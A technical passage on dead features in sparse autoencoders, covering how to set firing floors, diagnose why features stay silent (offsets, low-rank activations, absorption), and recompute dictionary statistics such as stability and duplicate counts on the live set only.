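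Ultra-low-frequency features can also fire together. Their encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction, and 95% of them fired on one input. One unusual document can therefore move thousands of features from dead to live, so the number of silent features varies more between samples than it would if features fired independently.

### Published cut-offs

Some published definitions of a dead feature require no firings over a stated number of tokens, and others set a minimum rate or count. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) uses a minimum rate of one in a million. The paper compares SAEs with a method that finds each input's code by optimization instead of with an encoder, and it evaluates the language dictionaries on 20 million tokens. A feature below the minimum rate fires fewer than 20 times on that sample, although the main text describes dead dictionary elements as never activated.

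The table converts several definitions of a dead feature to a common scale. The last column gives the 3/N limit for definitions that require a feature never to fire, and the cut-off itself for the others.

| Source | A feature counts as dead with | Rate per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mendoza-Smith | no firing in 5,000 tokens | 600 |
| Barez and colleagues | a rate below 0.01% | 100 |
| Lim and colleagues | fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens | 76 |
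| He and colleagues | no firing in 100,000 tokens | 30 |
| Choi and colleagues | a rate below one in a million | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | no firing in 10 million tokens of training | 0.3 |
| Li | no firing in the last 10 million activations of training | 0.3 |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | no firing in 60.8 million tokens | 0.05 |

The highest of these rates is about 12,000 times the lowest. Lim and colleagues treat features below their floor as not live, without calling them all dead, and Barez and colleagues offer 0.01% as an example to adapt to the situation. The choice of floor matters for the features that the text-writing model failed to activate. Their median rate is 45 firings per million tokens, so a feature at that rate would fire about 60 times in 1.31 million tokens. It would fail a floor of 100 firings on that sample and a minimum rate of 0.01% on a sample of any size,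 even though a large scan supplies thousands of examples of it.

Training windows, unlike the other cut-offs, are used to choose which features receive an extra loss meant to revive them, so mislabelling a live feature as dead does little harm. Gao and colleagues took their window of 10 million tokens from earlier work by Templeton and colleagues, whose SAE with 34 million features had 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead by this definition when they took no countermeasures.

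False alarms are also likely in a long run. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Over that run, a feature that fired at a steady average rate of once per million tokens would have about 40,000 gaps between firings. Each gap has a 0.0045% chance of exceeding 10 million tokens, so the feature would be labelled dead about twice on average. The weights also change during the window, so the count mixes many slightly different versions of the SAE. As a further precaution, Li counts no feature as dead until training has covered the first 10 million activations. To describe a finished SAE, the analyst should freeze the weights and start a new count.

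### What the floor should be

The right floor depends on how the live set will be used. If the aim is to delete features without changing any reconstruction on the dataset, the floor must be one firing. For other uses, each live feature must fire enough times to measure something about it.

Lim and colleagues set the floor at 100 firings because they wanted to predict from a single SAE which features would reappear in other training runs, and their predictors included averages over a feature's firings. The random error in the estimated firing rate is about 10% with 100 independent firings, compared with about 22% with 20.

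Interpreting a feature requires examples of it firing. De Schamphelaere and colleagues showed an explainer model 16 passages for each feature, then scored its written description on up to 20 other activating passages. Although they searched 16 million tokens, a second test set contained no activating passages for 29 of the 128 features in their rarest group. A floor of about 40 documents would provide enough passages for the examples and one test set.

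A higher floor also makes the label more repeatable. The next table gives the expected number of firings at which a feature has a 5% or a 95% chance of reaching the floor, assuming independent tokens:

| Floor | 5% chance of passing | 95% chance of passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 58 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 27.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 84 | 117 | 1.4 |

With a floor of one firing, features whose firing rates differ by as much as a factor of 58 can all be labeled live in one sample and dead in the next. Raising the floor to 100 on a sample of 1.31 million tokens limits this uncertainty to features with rates between about 64 and 89 firings per million tokens.

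Raising the floor without enlarging the sample labels more live features as dead, and the problem grows with the dictionary. A TopK SAE with k = 64 produces about 84 million firings on 1.31 million tokens. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is an average of about 5,100 firings each. In one with 16 million features, the average is about five, and at most 5% of the features could reach 100 firings, however healthy the SAE. A floor taken from a small dictionary would make a large one look almost entirely dead. The analyst should first choose the lowest firing rate that matters, then the count needed to measure it, and calculate N from both. For example, to catch 95% of the features that fire 10 times per million tokens with a floor of 20, N must be about 27.9/0.00001, or 2.8 million independent tokens. If those features fire in bursts, N must be larger.

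The floor should also include a minimum number of documents. In a corpus cut into 128-token sequences, a feature could fire 100 times in a single sequence and pass a floor meant to guarantee varied evidence.

### Three labels and a curve

A single division into live and dead hides the features between silence and the floor. Three labels avoid this:

- never seen: no firings in the sample
- seen but below the floor: at least one firing, but too few to pass
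- live: enough firings to pass

The results of Lim and colleagues show how large the middle group can be. They report the share of features that never fire as well as the share that clears the floor. If both come from the same tokens, the three groups in their SAEs with 8,192 features are:

| k | Never seen | Seen but below the floor | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 9.2% | 89.4% |
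| 256 | 69.3% | 9.3% | 21.4% |

At k = 128, counting every feature outside the live set as dead would give a dead share of 10.6%, more than seven times the share that never fired. At k = 256, most features outside the live set never fired in the sample. Those features could still have firing rates as high as 2 per million tokens, the 3/N limit for this sample.

A plot of live-set size against N shows whether the sample was large enough, and it needs only one run of the SAE. The analyst shuffles the documents, runs the SAE, and stores three extra numbers per feature, which are the positions in the token stream at which the feature reaches one firing, ten firings and the chosen floor. Sorting the positions for each floor gives its full curve. Without shuffling, a corpus that begins with prose and ends with code would produce a late jump in the curve that isn't caused by rare firing.

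The analyst should plot N on a logarithmic axis. The rise of the one-firing curve over a tenfold increase in N is then roughly the number of features with firing rates around 1/N. In the made-up dictionary above, the curve rises by 1,299 features between 100,000 and one million tokens, by 529 between one million and 10 million, and by 110 between 10 million and 100 million. If the curve is still rising at the end of the sample, the live-set size is a lower bound, and the analyst should report it with the rise over the last tenfold increase.

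A flat curve is good evidence that few features have rates near 1/N, but it cannot exclude a separate cluster of much rarer features. If the features in that cluster each fired once per billion tokens, the curve would still be flat at ten million tokens, and they would begin to show only after hundreds of millions. A sudden step in the curve usually means that one document activated many features at once. Those features should keep the label "seen but below the floor" until they fire in other documents too.

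## Finding out why a feature is silent

A feature that stays silent through ten million tokens may narrowly miss the cut-off now and then, or its pre-activations may be so far below the cut-off that no ordinary input could make them exceed it. The firing count is zero in both cases, but the pre-activations show which one applies. The program that counts firings already computes the pre-activations, so diagnosis requires recording only a few extra numbers per feature.

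### What to record

Write μ for the average activation vector over the dataset and w_j for the encoder row of feature j. The feature's pre-activation then splits into two parts:

p_j(x) = [w_j·(μ − b) + offset_j] + w_j·(x − μ)

The part in square brackets is the same for every input and equals the feature's average score. The last term averages zero and carries everything the feature can respond to. For each feature, the analyst should keep:

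- the largest score over the data
- the average score and its standard deviation
- the two halves of the average, w_j·(μ − b) and offset_j
- the cosine between w_j and μ − b, which is the feature's alignment with the mean
- in a TopK SAE, the best rank the feature reached on any input

Ranking every feature on every token is slow, but ranking only the silent ones on a random sample of perhaps 100,000 tokens is enough.

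Simon and colleagues name two kinds of silence. A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its largest score is below zero. It is dead-by-TopK if some of its scores are positive but none ever ranks among the top k. (In a JumpReLU SAE, the counterpart of the second kind is a largest score between zero and the learned threshold.)

The standard deviation of a feature's scores shows how far the feature is from firing. Suppose a feature has an average score of −9, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a largest score of −5.6. It would need an input more than 11 standard deviations above its average to fire, so a larger sample of similar text is unlikely to help.

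### A large mean can decide which features fire

Simon and colleagues attribute much of this silence to a large constant offset shared by the activation vectors. In their toy case, one entry of every vector is about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large entry adds about 10 to a feature's pre-activation on every input, so the feature always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires. Whether a feature fires depends on the input only if its weight on that entry is very close to zero.

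They measure the severity of the offset by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry and the bars denote length. From γ they predict the share of features that are dead before training starts, when both biases are zero and each encoder row is a random direction of length one.

The constant part of a feature's score, called the shift, is then w_j·μ. Across features, shifts follow roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The varying part, the signal, has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, so shifts are γ times as spread out as signals. Over N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where

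C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is too negative for a signal of that size to overcome. The √d cancels, and the expected share of such features is

Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE, the feature also has to beat the competition. When γ is large, nearly the same k features win on every input, namely those with the largest shifts. The cut-off therefore stays close to the shift that only k of the n features exceed, which is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the average shift. The share of features that never reach it is about

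Φ(t_k − C/γ)

For example, take γ = 15, N = 100,000, k = 64 and n = 8,192. C is 4.26 and t_k is 2.42, so C/γ is 0.284 and

Φ(−0.284) ≈ 39%

Φ(2.42 − 0.284) = Φ(2.136) ≈ 98%

The 98% of features that never reach the cut-off include the 39% that never score above zero. About 60% of all features therefore score above zero on some input but never reach the cut-off. Roughly 130 of the 8,192 features are alive. Simon and colleagues measured a γ of about 15 for both AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, and about 98% of features were dead at the start in both cases.

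Increasing the sample from 100,000 inputs to ten million raises C to 5.20 but lowers the ReLU share only from 39% to 36%. At γ = 2, the same increase lowers the share from 1.7% to 0.5%. Whether a larger sample is worth collecting therefore depends on γ as well as on firing rates.

### How well the formulas fit real activations

Simon and colleagues set γ directly in artificial data and found that the share of dead features rose with it every time, whether they changed the mean or the spread. They also used real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer, covering 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. There, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK.

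These are rank correlations, so they show that γ ranks layers well but don't show that the predicted percentages are exact. The 454 points also describe untrained SAEs, and they are not fully independent, since many are neighbouring layers of one model.

Simon and colleagues normalized every vector before computing γ, because a few very long vectors inflate σ and make γ look too small. Rescaling a token's vector multiplies all its initial scores by the same factor, so normalization can't change their order. Without it, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, which is the wrong sign.

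The ReLU formula tends to overpredict when the signal has heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.26, which lowers the predicted share at γ = 10 from about a third to about a fifth. An analyst with a finished SAE doesn't need the formula for individual features, since the recorded largest scores already reflect the tails.

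If a constant offset causes the silence, removing it should make the features fire. Simon and colleagues tested this by setting the SAE's bias b to the centre of the activations before training. On ESM3, without any other revival method, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 83% to almost none. On AlphaFold3, the share fell from 98% to less than 5%. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training, compared with almost none after training with centring. The extra live features were useful, as a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73.

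"Centre" here means the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors. The mean is usually close to it, but a few very large vectors can pull the mean away from the rest. At layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead with no centring, 89% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. An analyst who measures alignment with the mean should exclude massive activations first to avoid the same distortion.

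A released SAE that was trained without centring should still be given uncentred inputs, since centring them would create a mismatch. The more likely mistake is failing to subtract the mean when training did. This shifts every feature's pre-activation by w_j·μ, which silences features that point against the mean and makes features that point along it fire constantly. If a dictionary has many features of both kinds, the analyst should check the preprocessing.

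### What training changes

In principle, an SAE could learn to set b equal to the mean μ, which would make w_j·(μ − b) zero, but Simon and colleagues found that this takes a long time. In their artificial data, b had reached about 90% of the mean after two million training steps with γ = 20, but only 50–70% with γ of 30 or more. On AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, b had covered less than 0.3% of the distance after 100,000 steps.

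One reason is that the features learn the mean μ before b does. A feature that points along μ can reproduce it with a small change in weights, because large inputs multiply those weights. Little error then remains to push b in the right direction.

The two kinds of dead feature recover differently. At γ = 20, dead-by-TopK features began to fire within about 200,000 steps, as the winning features' scores fell and places in the top k opened up. Dead-by-ReLU features could recover only after b changed, and they never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze b.

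The same fall in scores also pushes some features below zero. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the dead-by-TopK share dropped by 79 percentage points while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76. So a feature whose largest score is negative in the finished SAE may have started out dead by TopK, or even live, and only saved checkpoints can show which.

Features can also die when the SAE is centred. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had no dead features at the start, and about 80% died under the strongest sparsity penalty. In such a case w_j·(μ − b) should be small, so a low average score would have to come from offset_j. A low average is not suspicious by itself, because a healthy detector for something rare also scores well below zero on most tokens. Unlike a dead feature, it also has a few very high scores.

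### Activations that vary in few directions

Some features don't make the top k because their scores hardly vary. The variance of a feature's score is w_jᵀ K w_j, where w_j is the feature's encoder row and K is the covariance matrix of the activations. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, a feature whose encoder row points elsewhere has nearly the same score on every input, and features whose scores vary more outrank it.

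Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to the high death rates of SAEs trained on attention outputs. They use the effective rank to measure how many directions the activations use. To compute it, they divide the singular values of the centred activation matrix by their sum, then take the exponential of the entropy of these normalised values. The effective rank equals the activation dimension d if all singular values are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. It was around 60% of d for attention outputs and around 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

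They then trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096. The table gives the share of features that never fired over 10 million tokens:

| Activations | Effective rank | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
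| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

At every layer and every k, attention outputs have far more dead features. But effective rank cannot fully explain how many features die. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, but at k = 32, 45.7% of features are dead at layer 15 and 0.26% at layer 23.

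An intervention gives better evidence than the correlation. Wang and colleagues projected the SAE's random starting directions onto the 768 directions in which the activations vary most. With k = 50 at layer 15, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made the problem worse, so the improvement comes from matching the data and not merely from starting in fewer dimensions.

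With a million features, 87% were dead under ordinary training. Wang and colleagues got this below 1%, but to do so they also had to change the optimizer. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients. When a feature has been silent for a while, this average is out of date and can cause an oversized update that silences the feature again after it next fires. They switched to SparseAdam, which updates only the features that receive a gradient. Without that switch, many features stayed dead at this size, so the fall from 87% does not measure the effect of low rank alone.

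Wang and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is unresolved. Their SAEs also started with both biases at zero, so a constant offset may have contributed to the deaths. Simon and colleagues isolated the effect of low rank more cleanly in an extreme case, the genomic model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Centring the data reduced the share of features dead at the start only from 96% to 73%, and all the remaining dead features were dead-by-TopK. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction reduced the dead share to zero. Before that rescaling, the median variance of the live features' scores was 2.9 times that of the dead features' scores.

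There was no sharp cutoff, because a feature that follows the same signal as a stronger one but varies less will peak on the same inputs and still lose to the stronger one there. A low standard deviation therefore suggests this cause but doesn't prove it.

For centred data, Simon and colleagues expect trouble when the effective rank is below about 2% of d. That figure isn't comparable to the 60% above, because they compute effective rank from variances, which are squared singular values, and squaring gives the largest ones more weight.

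### Near-zero and strongly negative scores

Bolik and colleagues examined the features that a noun loses when adjectives precede it. They read a score near zero as a sign that the activation vector is largely unrelated to the feature's encoder row. A strongly negative score would mean that the vector contains something that points against that row.

Their question concerns one input at a time, but the same distinction applies to the largest score of a feature that is silent on a whole dataset. If that score is just below the cut-off, the feature is a borderline case. A score far below the cut-off suggests a constant offset, a low encoder offset or a corpus that lacks the relevant content.

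Whether a value counts as "near zero" depends on the scale. For SAEs without learned thresholds, Bolik and colleagues justify their limit of 0.1 by the angles at which directions in a high-dimensional space count as almost perpendicular. But a pre-activation, unlike an angle, grows with the length of the activation vector and includes the feature's offset, so 0.1 can be a tiny distance in one SAE and a large one in another. Dividing the distance to the cut-off by the standard deviation of the feature's score makes it comparable across SAEs.

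A strongly negative score can also reveal something about the concept. In the opposite pairs that Bal examined, the closest feature was silent because the concept pushed the activation vector in the opposite direction.

### Absorption: a specific feature fires in place of a general one

A live feature can fail to fire on inputs that match its apparent meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes one way this happens. When a general concept always accompanies a specific one, the SAE can build the general direction into the specific feature and leave the general feature off when both concepts are present, so one fewer feature fires.

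Chanin and colleagues' toy model has four concepts with perpendicular directions of length one. Concept 0 occurs in 25% of the inputs, and concept 1 in 5%, always together with concept 0. An SAE with four features learned one feature that fires for concept 0 only when concept 1 is absent. A second feature fires for concept 1, and its decoder direction is the sum of the directions of concepts 0 and 1. When they made the concepts independent, the SAE recovered all four.

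If the two concept directions are f_0 and f_1, separate features reconstruct f_0 + f_1 with two code values of 1, which sum to 2. A single feature along (f_0 + f_1)/√2 reconstructs it with one code value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a penalty on the sum of the code values favours the single feature. In a TopK SAE, using the single feature frees one of the k places for another feature.

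In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with the letter S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the letter S. Feature 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on the tokens where it fires, so the two features add about the same amount of the probe's direction.

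Setting feature 1085 to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting it to zero had no significant effect. So the model was getting the letter from the part of feature 1085 that overlaps with the probe.

Absorption also makes near-zero scores harder to interpret. In the toy model, an encoder row of f_0 − f_1 is enough to keep the general feature silent when both concepts are present. Concept 0 then contributes +1 to the score and concept 1 contributes −1. These large contributions cancel exactly, so the zero score doesn't mean that the vector is unrelated to the feature. A probe for the general concept would show that the concept is still present.

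It is still uncertain how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the general features are completely silent and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

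Absorption does not explain every missing firing either. Matryoshka SAEs are trained in a way that is meant to reduce absorption, but Bolik and colleagues found much the same losses in them as in other types of SAE.

Absorption normally stops a general feature from firing on some occurrences of its concept, but not all of them. It could make the feature look dead only if more specific features covered every occurrence of the concept in the dataset. This is more likely in a narrow corpus than in a broad one.

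### What a dead feature's direction can mean

The decoder direction of a dead feature looks like any other, and researchers sometimes interpret it. Its possible meaning depends on how the training recipe handles silent features.

If the training recipe does nothing to dead features, a dead feature's direction is roughly the one it had when it last fired, or its random starting direction if it never fired. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, for example, was trained without a separate loss for dead features.

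Resampling replaces the direction of a feature that has not fired. In the version described in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the program draws a random input for each such feature and computes the residual x − x_hat. It scales the residual to length one, copies it into the feature's decoder column, sets the encoder row to a tenth of the same vector, and sets the offset to zero. If the feature still never fires, its direction is just the SAE's error on one input. That direction may closely resemble real activations, but this is not evidence that the SAE has learned a concept.

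An auxiliary loss continuously trains the decoder directions of dead features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a version of Gao and colleagues' method adapted for transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output. This method takes the highest-scoring features among those silent for a set number of training steps and trains them to reconstruct the error the live features leave. A dead feature can therefore have a decoder direction fitted to real data even though its code value in the main computation is always zero.

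The auxiliary loss does not train every dead feature. Its path usually contains a ReLU, which passes no gradient to a feature with a negative score. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) confirms this in a synthetic test and replaces the ReLU with a leaky function that passes a gradient at negative scores. A feature's largest score therefore also helps in interpreting its direction. Under the usual auxiliary loss, a dead feature that sometimes scores above zero probably points along leftover error. One that has scored below zero since the start of training probably still points in a random direction.

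A low dead count can also depend heavily on how the SAE was trained. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen3-8B with 16,384 features, trained without an auxiliary loss. With a standard encoder, 61%, 83% and 78% of their features were dead at layers 9, 18 and 27. The paper's main runs, which used the loss and had 65,536 features, ended with almost no dead features.

Revived features may contribute little to reconstruction, however. In the million-feature SAEs of Wang and colleagues, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead features than the better starting directions did alone, but gave worse reconstruction.

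### From record to cause

A mismatch between the data and the SAE can produce several of the records below, so the analyst should rule that out first.

| Observed record | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score far below zero, mostly because of w_j·(μ − b) | Constant offset in the activations | Compare b with the centre of the activations, and look for features that always fire |
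| Largest score far below zero, mostly because of offset_j | Sparsity pressure or unstable training, or a detector for absent content | Run text from other domains, and inspect earlier checkpoints if they exist |
| Largest score just below the cut-off, or best rank just outside the top k | Rare firing or a borderline decision | Enlarge the sample, and apply a slightly looser rule |
| Positive scores but poor ranks, and the same winners on nearly every input, all aligned with the mean | Constant offset acting through the top-k contest | Compute γ with μ − b in place of μ |
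| Positive scores but poor ranks, with a low standard deviation and little alignment with the mean | Activations that vary in few directions | Compute the effective rank after centring, and the share of w_j in the leading directions |
| Silent on this corpus, but fires on another | Missing content | Report firing counts for each domain |
| Fires in general, but not on some inputs that contain its concept, where a more specific feature fires | Absorption | Train a probe for the concept, then set the specific feature to zero with and without the probe's direction |
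| Strongly negative for one concept, but fires for another | Two concepts stored in opposite directions | Search for the closest decoder direction again, keeping the sign of the cosine |

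## Recomputing dictionary statistics on the live set

Once the live set is known, any statistic of the decoder can be computed a second time without the features that don't belong to it. There are four steps:

1. Fix the live set, with its dataset, firing rule and floor, before looking at the statistic. Otherwise it is easy to settle on the floor that gives the preferred answer.
2. Delete every other feature's column from W_dec. Call the narrower matrix W_L.
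3. Recompute the statistic from W_L alone.
4. Report the values for W_dec and W_L side by side, with the number of features removed. Split that number into features that never fired and features that fired but fell below the floor.

In step 3, values that depend on the other columns, such as leverage, nearest neighbours and duplicates, have to be recomputed from the live columns alone. Computing them from the full decoder and then averaging over the live features gives the wrong result. In the earlier two-dimensional leverage example, it gives 0.75 instead of 1.

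Some statistics also change because fewer columns remain. For example, the lower bound on cross-talk falls by about a quarter when a dictionary with d = 512 shrinks from 8,192 columns to 1,750. A useful control is to delete the same number of columns at random from the full decoder, and to repeat this several times. If the value for W_L lies within the range of these random deletions, the smaller column count is enough to explain the change.

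### Stability across training runs

The SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m are a good test case, because the share of live features differs so much between them. For each k there are three SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on the same data in the same order and differing only in their random starting weights. A feature counts as stable if both of the other SAEs contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. After one billion training tokens, the results for one of the three seeds were:

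| k | Live | Stable, as a share of all features | Stable, as a share of live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 66% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 16% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, which assumes that no feature below the floor is stable. Lim and colleagues report the 16%, but they compare it with the all-feature figures of 64% and 56%; the like-for-like figures are 66% and 62%. The choice of floor also affects the stable share. At k = 256, 30.7% of features fired at least once, and dividing the same number of stable features by that larger group would give 11%.

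So dead features explain part of the gap. The stable share of all features is the live share times the stable share among live features. From k = 64 to k = 256, the stable share of all features falls by a factor of 19, the live share by a factor of 4.5, and the stable share among live features by a factor of 4.2. The two causes are therefore about equally important on a multiplicative scale. If the SAE at k = 256 had as many live features as the one at k = 64, with the same stable share among them as it has now, 15% of all its features would be stable, still far below the 64% at k = 64.

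Lim and colleagues also tested whether the 0.7 threshold was too strict at k = 256. For each k, they set a new threshold from the similarities between randomly chosen features. With these thresholds, at most 15% of features had a match at k = 256, compared with at least 65.7% at the lower values of k. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a smaller decline on GPT-2, where the share of stable features fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80.

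Even so, the live-only figure may understate the effect of feature death. A live feature can be stable only if it has a match in both of the other SAEs. If those SAEs have lost as many features as the first, each has only about 1,750 live candidates, and two runs that each keep 1,750 features could easily keep different ones. Training SAEs with about 1,750 features at k = 256, and keeping them all alive, would show how much of the remaining gap this explains. The live features also differ in kind, firing on about 15% of tokens on average at k = 256 and 0.8% at k = 64.

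Removing dead features can reverse a ranking. In the same paper, 57.2% of all features were stable in an SAE for GPT-2 small and 56.2% in one for Pythia-410m, both trained on 500 million tokens with k = 64. But 97.3% of the GPT-2 features were live, compared with 91.9% of the Pythia features. Counting only live features raises the stable shares to 59% and 61%, which puts Pythia-410m ahead. The differences are small and come from one seed each, and the reversal again assumes that features below the floor are unstable.

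The paper's best single predictor of stability is neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same SAE. At k = 64, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues applied the firing floor to the features being classified, partly so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting dead features.

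Crowding should also be recomputed among live columns only, because a live feature surrounded by ten dead columns looks crowded in the decoder although nothing near it ever fires. At k = 64 this can hardly matter, because under 3% of the columns are below the floor. At k = 256 nearly four in five are, and the full set of six predictors did much worse there, at 71% against 87%. There are other possible reasons for that drop, but recomputing crowding would be an easy check. Matching between SAEs should also be limited to live features, because a live feature whose only partner is dead has not really reappeared.

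### Checking that matched features fire together

A feature's high-cosine match could be a nearby direction instead of its true counterpart, especially in crowded regions. Lim and colleagues therefore correlated the code values of each stable feature with those of its match on the evaluation tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 at both k = 64 and k = 128.

They ran the same test on three controls: the second-best match, the feature's nearest neighbour in its own SAE, and a random feature with a similar firing rate. None had a median above 0.03. Agreement was also strongest among the most crowded features, where a mix-up seemed most likely. At k = 64, the median was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

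This is strong evidence that a decoder match in these SAEs usually finds a feature that is active on the same inputs. The paper gives no correlation for k = 256, so the 16% there is based on decoder directions alone. The test also can't be run on a dead feature, because its code value never varies and its correlation with anything is therefore undefined.

### Counting duplicates

Choi and colleagues remove dead features before they look for duplicates, using their cut-off of one firing per million tokens. They then group the remaining decoder directions by complete-linkage clustering, in which every pair in a group must have a cosine above the threshold. If feature A is close to B and B is close to C, but A and C are far apart, complete linkage won't put all three in one group, whereas a method that follows chains of neighbours would. Every feature in a group of two or more counts as a duplicate.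 The reported number is the average over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The order of the steps matters because a live feature with a dead twin isn't redundant in use. The denominator matters as well, as four versions of their method on Pythia-160M show. Each has 12,288 features, and the last two columns follow from the published counts:

| Version | Dead | Duplicated | Duplicates, share of all | Duplicates, share of live |
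|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse coding | 9,767 | 2,144 | 17% | 85% |
| With refitting of code values | 0 | 3,191 | 26% | 26% |
| With a penalty on similar features | 8,652 | 239 | 2% | 7% |
| With both | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Plain sparse coding has fewer duplicates than the version with refitting by raw count, but it is far more redundant among live features, where only 377 of 2,521 are distinct. Choi and colleagues' summary measure, the usable fraction, avoids this problem by subtracting both dead and duplicated features from the total. It is 0.03 for plain sparse coding and 0.74 for the version with refitting.

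The scores for agreement between training runs still average over all features, live or dead. For plain sparse coding, the mean cosine between matched decoder directions is 0.29, but about 79% of its features are dead, so this average doesn't show how well the live ones match. The live features' mean would be close to 1 if the dead features averaged 0.11, but only 0.29 if the dead features also averaged 0.29.

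The matching score for code values is 0.17. If it counts dead features as zero, the average over live features would be about 0.8. That would be surprisingly good for a version the paper treats as a severe failure, although duplicates would raise the score, since a feature with several near-copies is easier to match. Choi and colleagues saw signs of this in the version with refitting, whose decoder agreement fell once they removed duplicates. Reports should therefore give the live-only score both before and after removing duplicates.

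### Conditioning of the active columns

When decoder directions are nearly parallel, very different codes can give almost the same reconstruction. The condition number measures this. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compute it from the columns that are active in one batch. If D_A contains those columns, they form the Gram matrix D_Aᵀ D_A and divide its largest eigenvalue by its smallest:

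κ = λ_max / max(λ_min, ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For two columns of length one with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. So κ is 1 when the columns are perpendicular, 19 when c is 0.9 and 199 when c is 0.99. A dead copy of a live column would make the full Gram matrix singular, and therefore its κ enormous, without affecting any code.

In one synthetic test with strongly correlated true directions, the active columns had a κ of about 21 under the paper's new training method and about 769 under a simpler related method. The new method penalises the squared code values and adjusts each feature's sparsity penalty according to how active that feature has been.

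κ needs careful interpretation when a batch activates more than d features, because their columns cannot all be independent. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero, and κ mostly reflects the choice of ε or rounding error. This may have happened on Pythia-70m, where d is 512 and the simpler method gave dense codes with a median κ above 10^13. An analyst should always report the number of active columns next to κ.

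A whole live set nearly always has more than d members, so the same formula doesn't work for it. The d × d matrix W_L W_Lᵀ does. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_LᵀW_L, and its condition number measures how evenly the live directions cover the activation space. In the two-dimensional example, the condition number is 1 for the live columns and 2 once the dead column is included. Even coverage doesn't guarantee that the codes in one batch are easy to tell apart, or vice versa.

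A single batch is also a poor sample of the live set. Chaudhry and colleagues find the share of features silent in one batch too noisy, so they judge whether features are dead over 10,000 training steps. The set of active columns varies between batches too, so the median κ over many batches is more informative than κ from one batch.

Their results on Llama-3.1-8B show how dead columns can take over a summary statistic. For each of 131,072 features, they find the highest absolute cosine with any other column. At about 128 active features per token, the results were:

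| SAE | Dead | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80.3% | 0.100 | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| New method | 39.3% | 0.087 | 0.218 | 0.989 |

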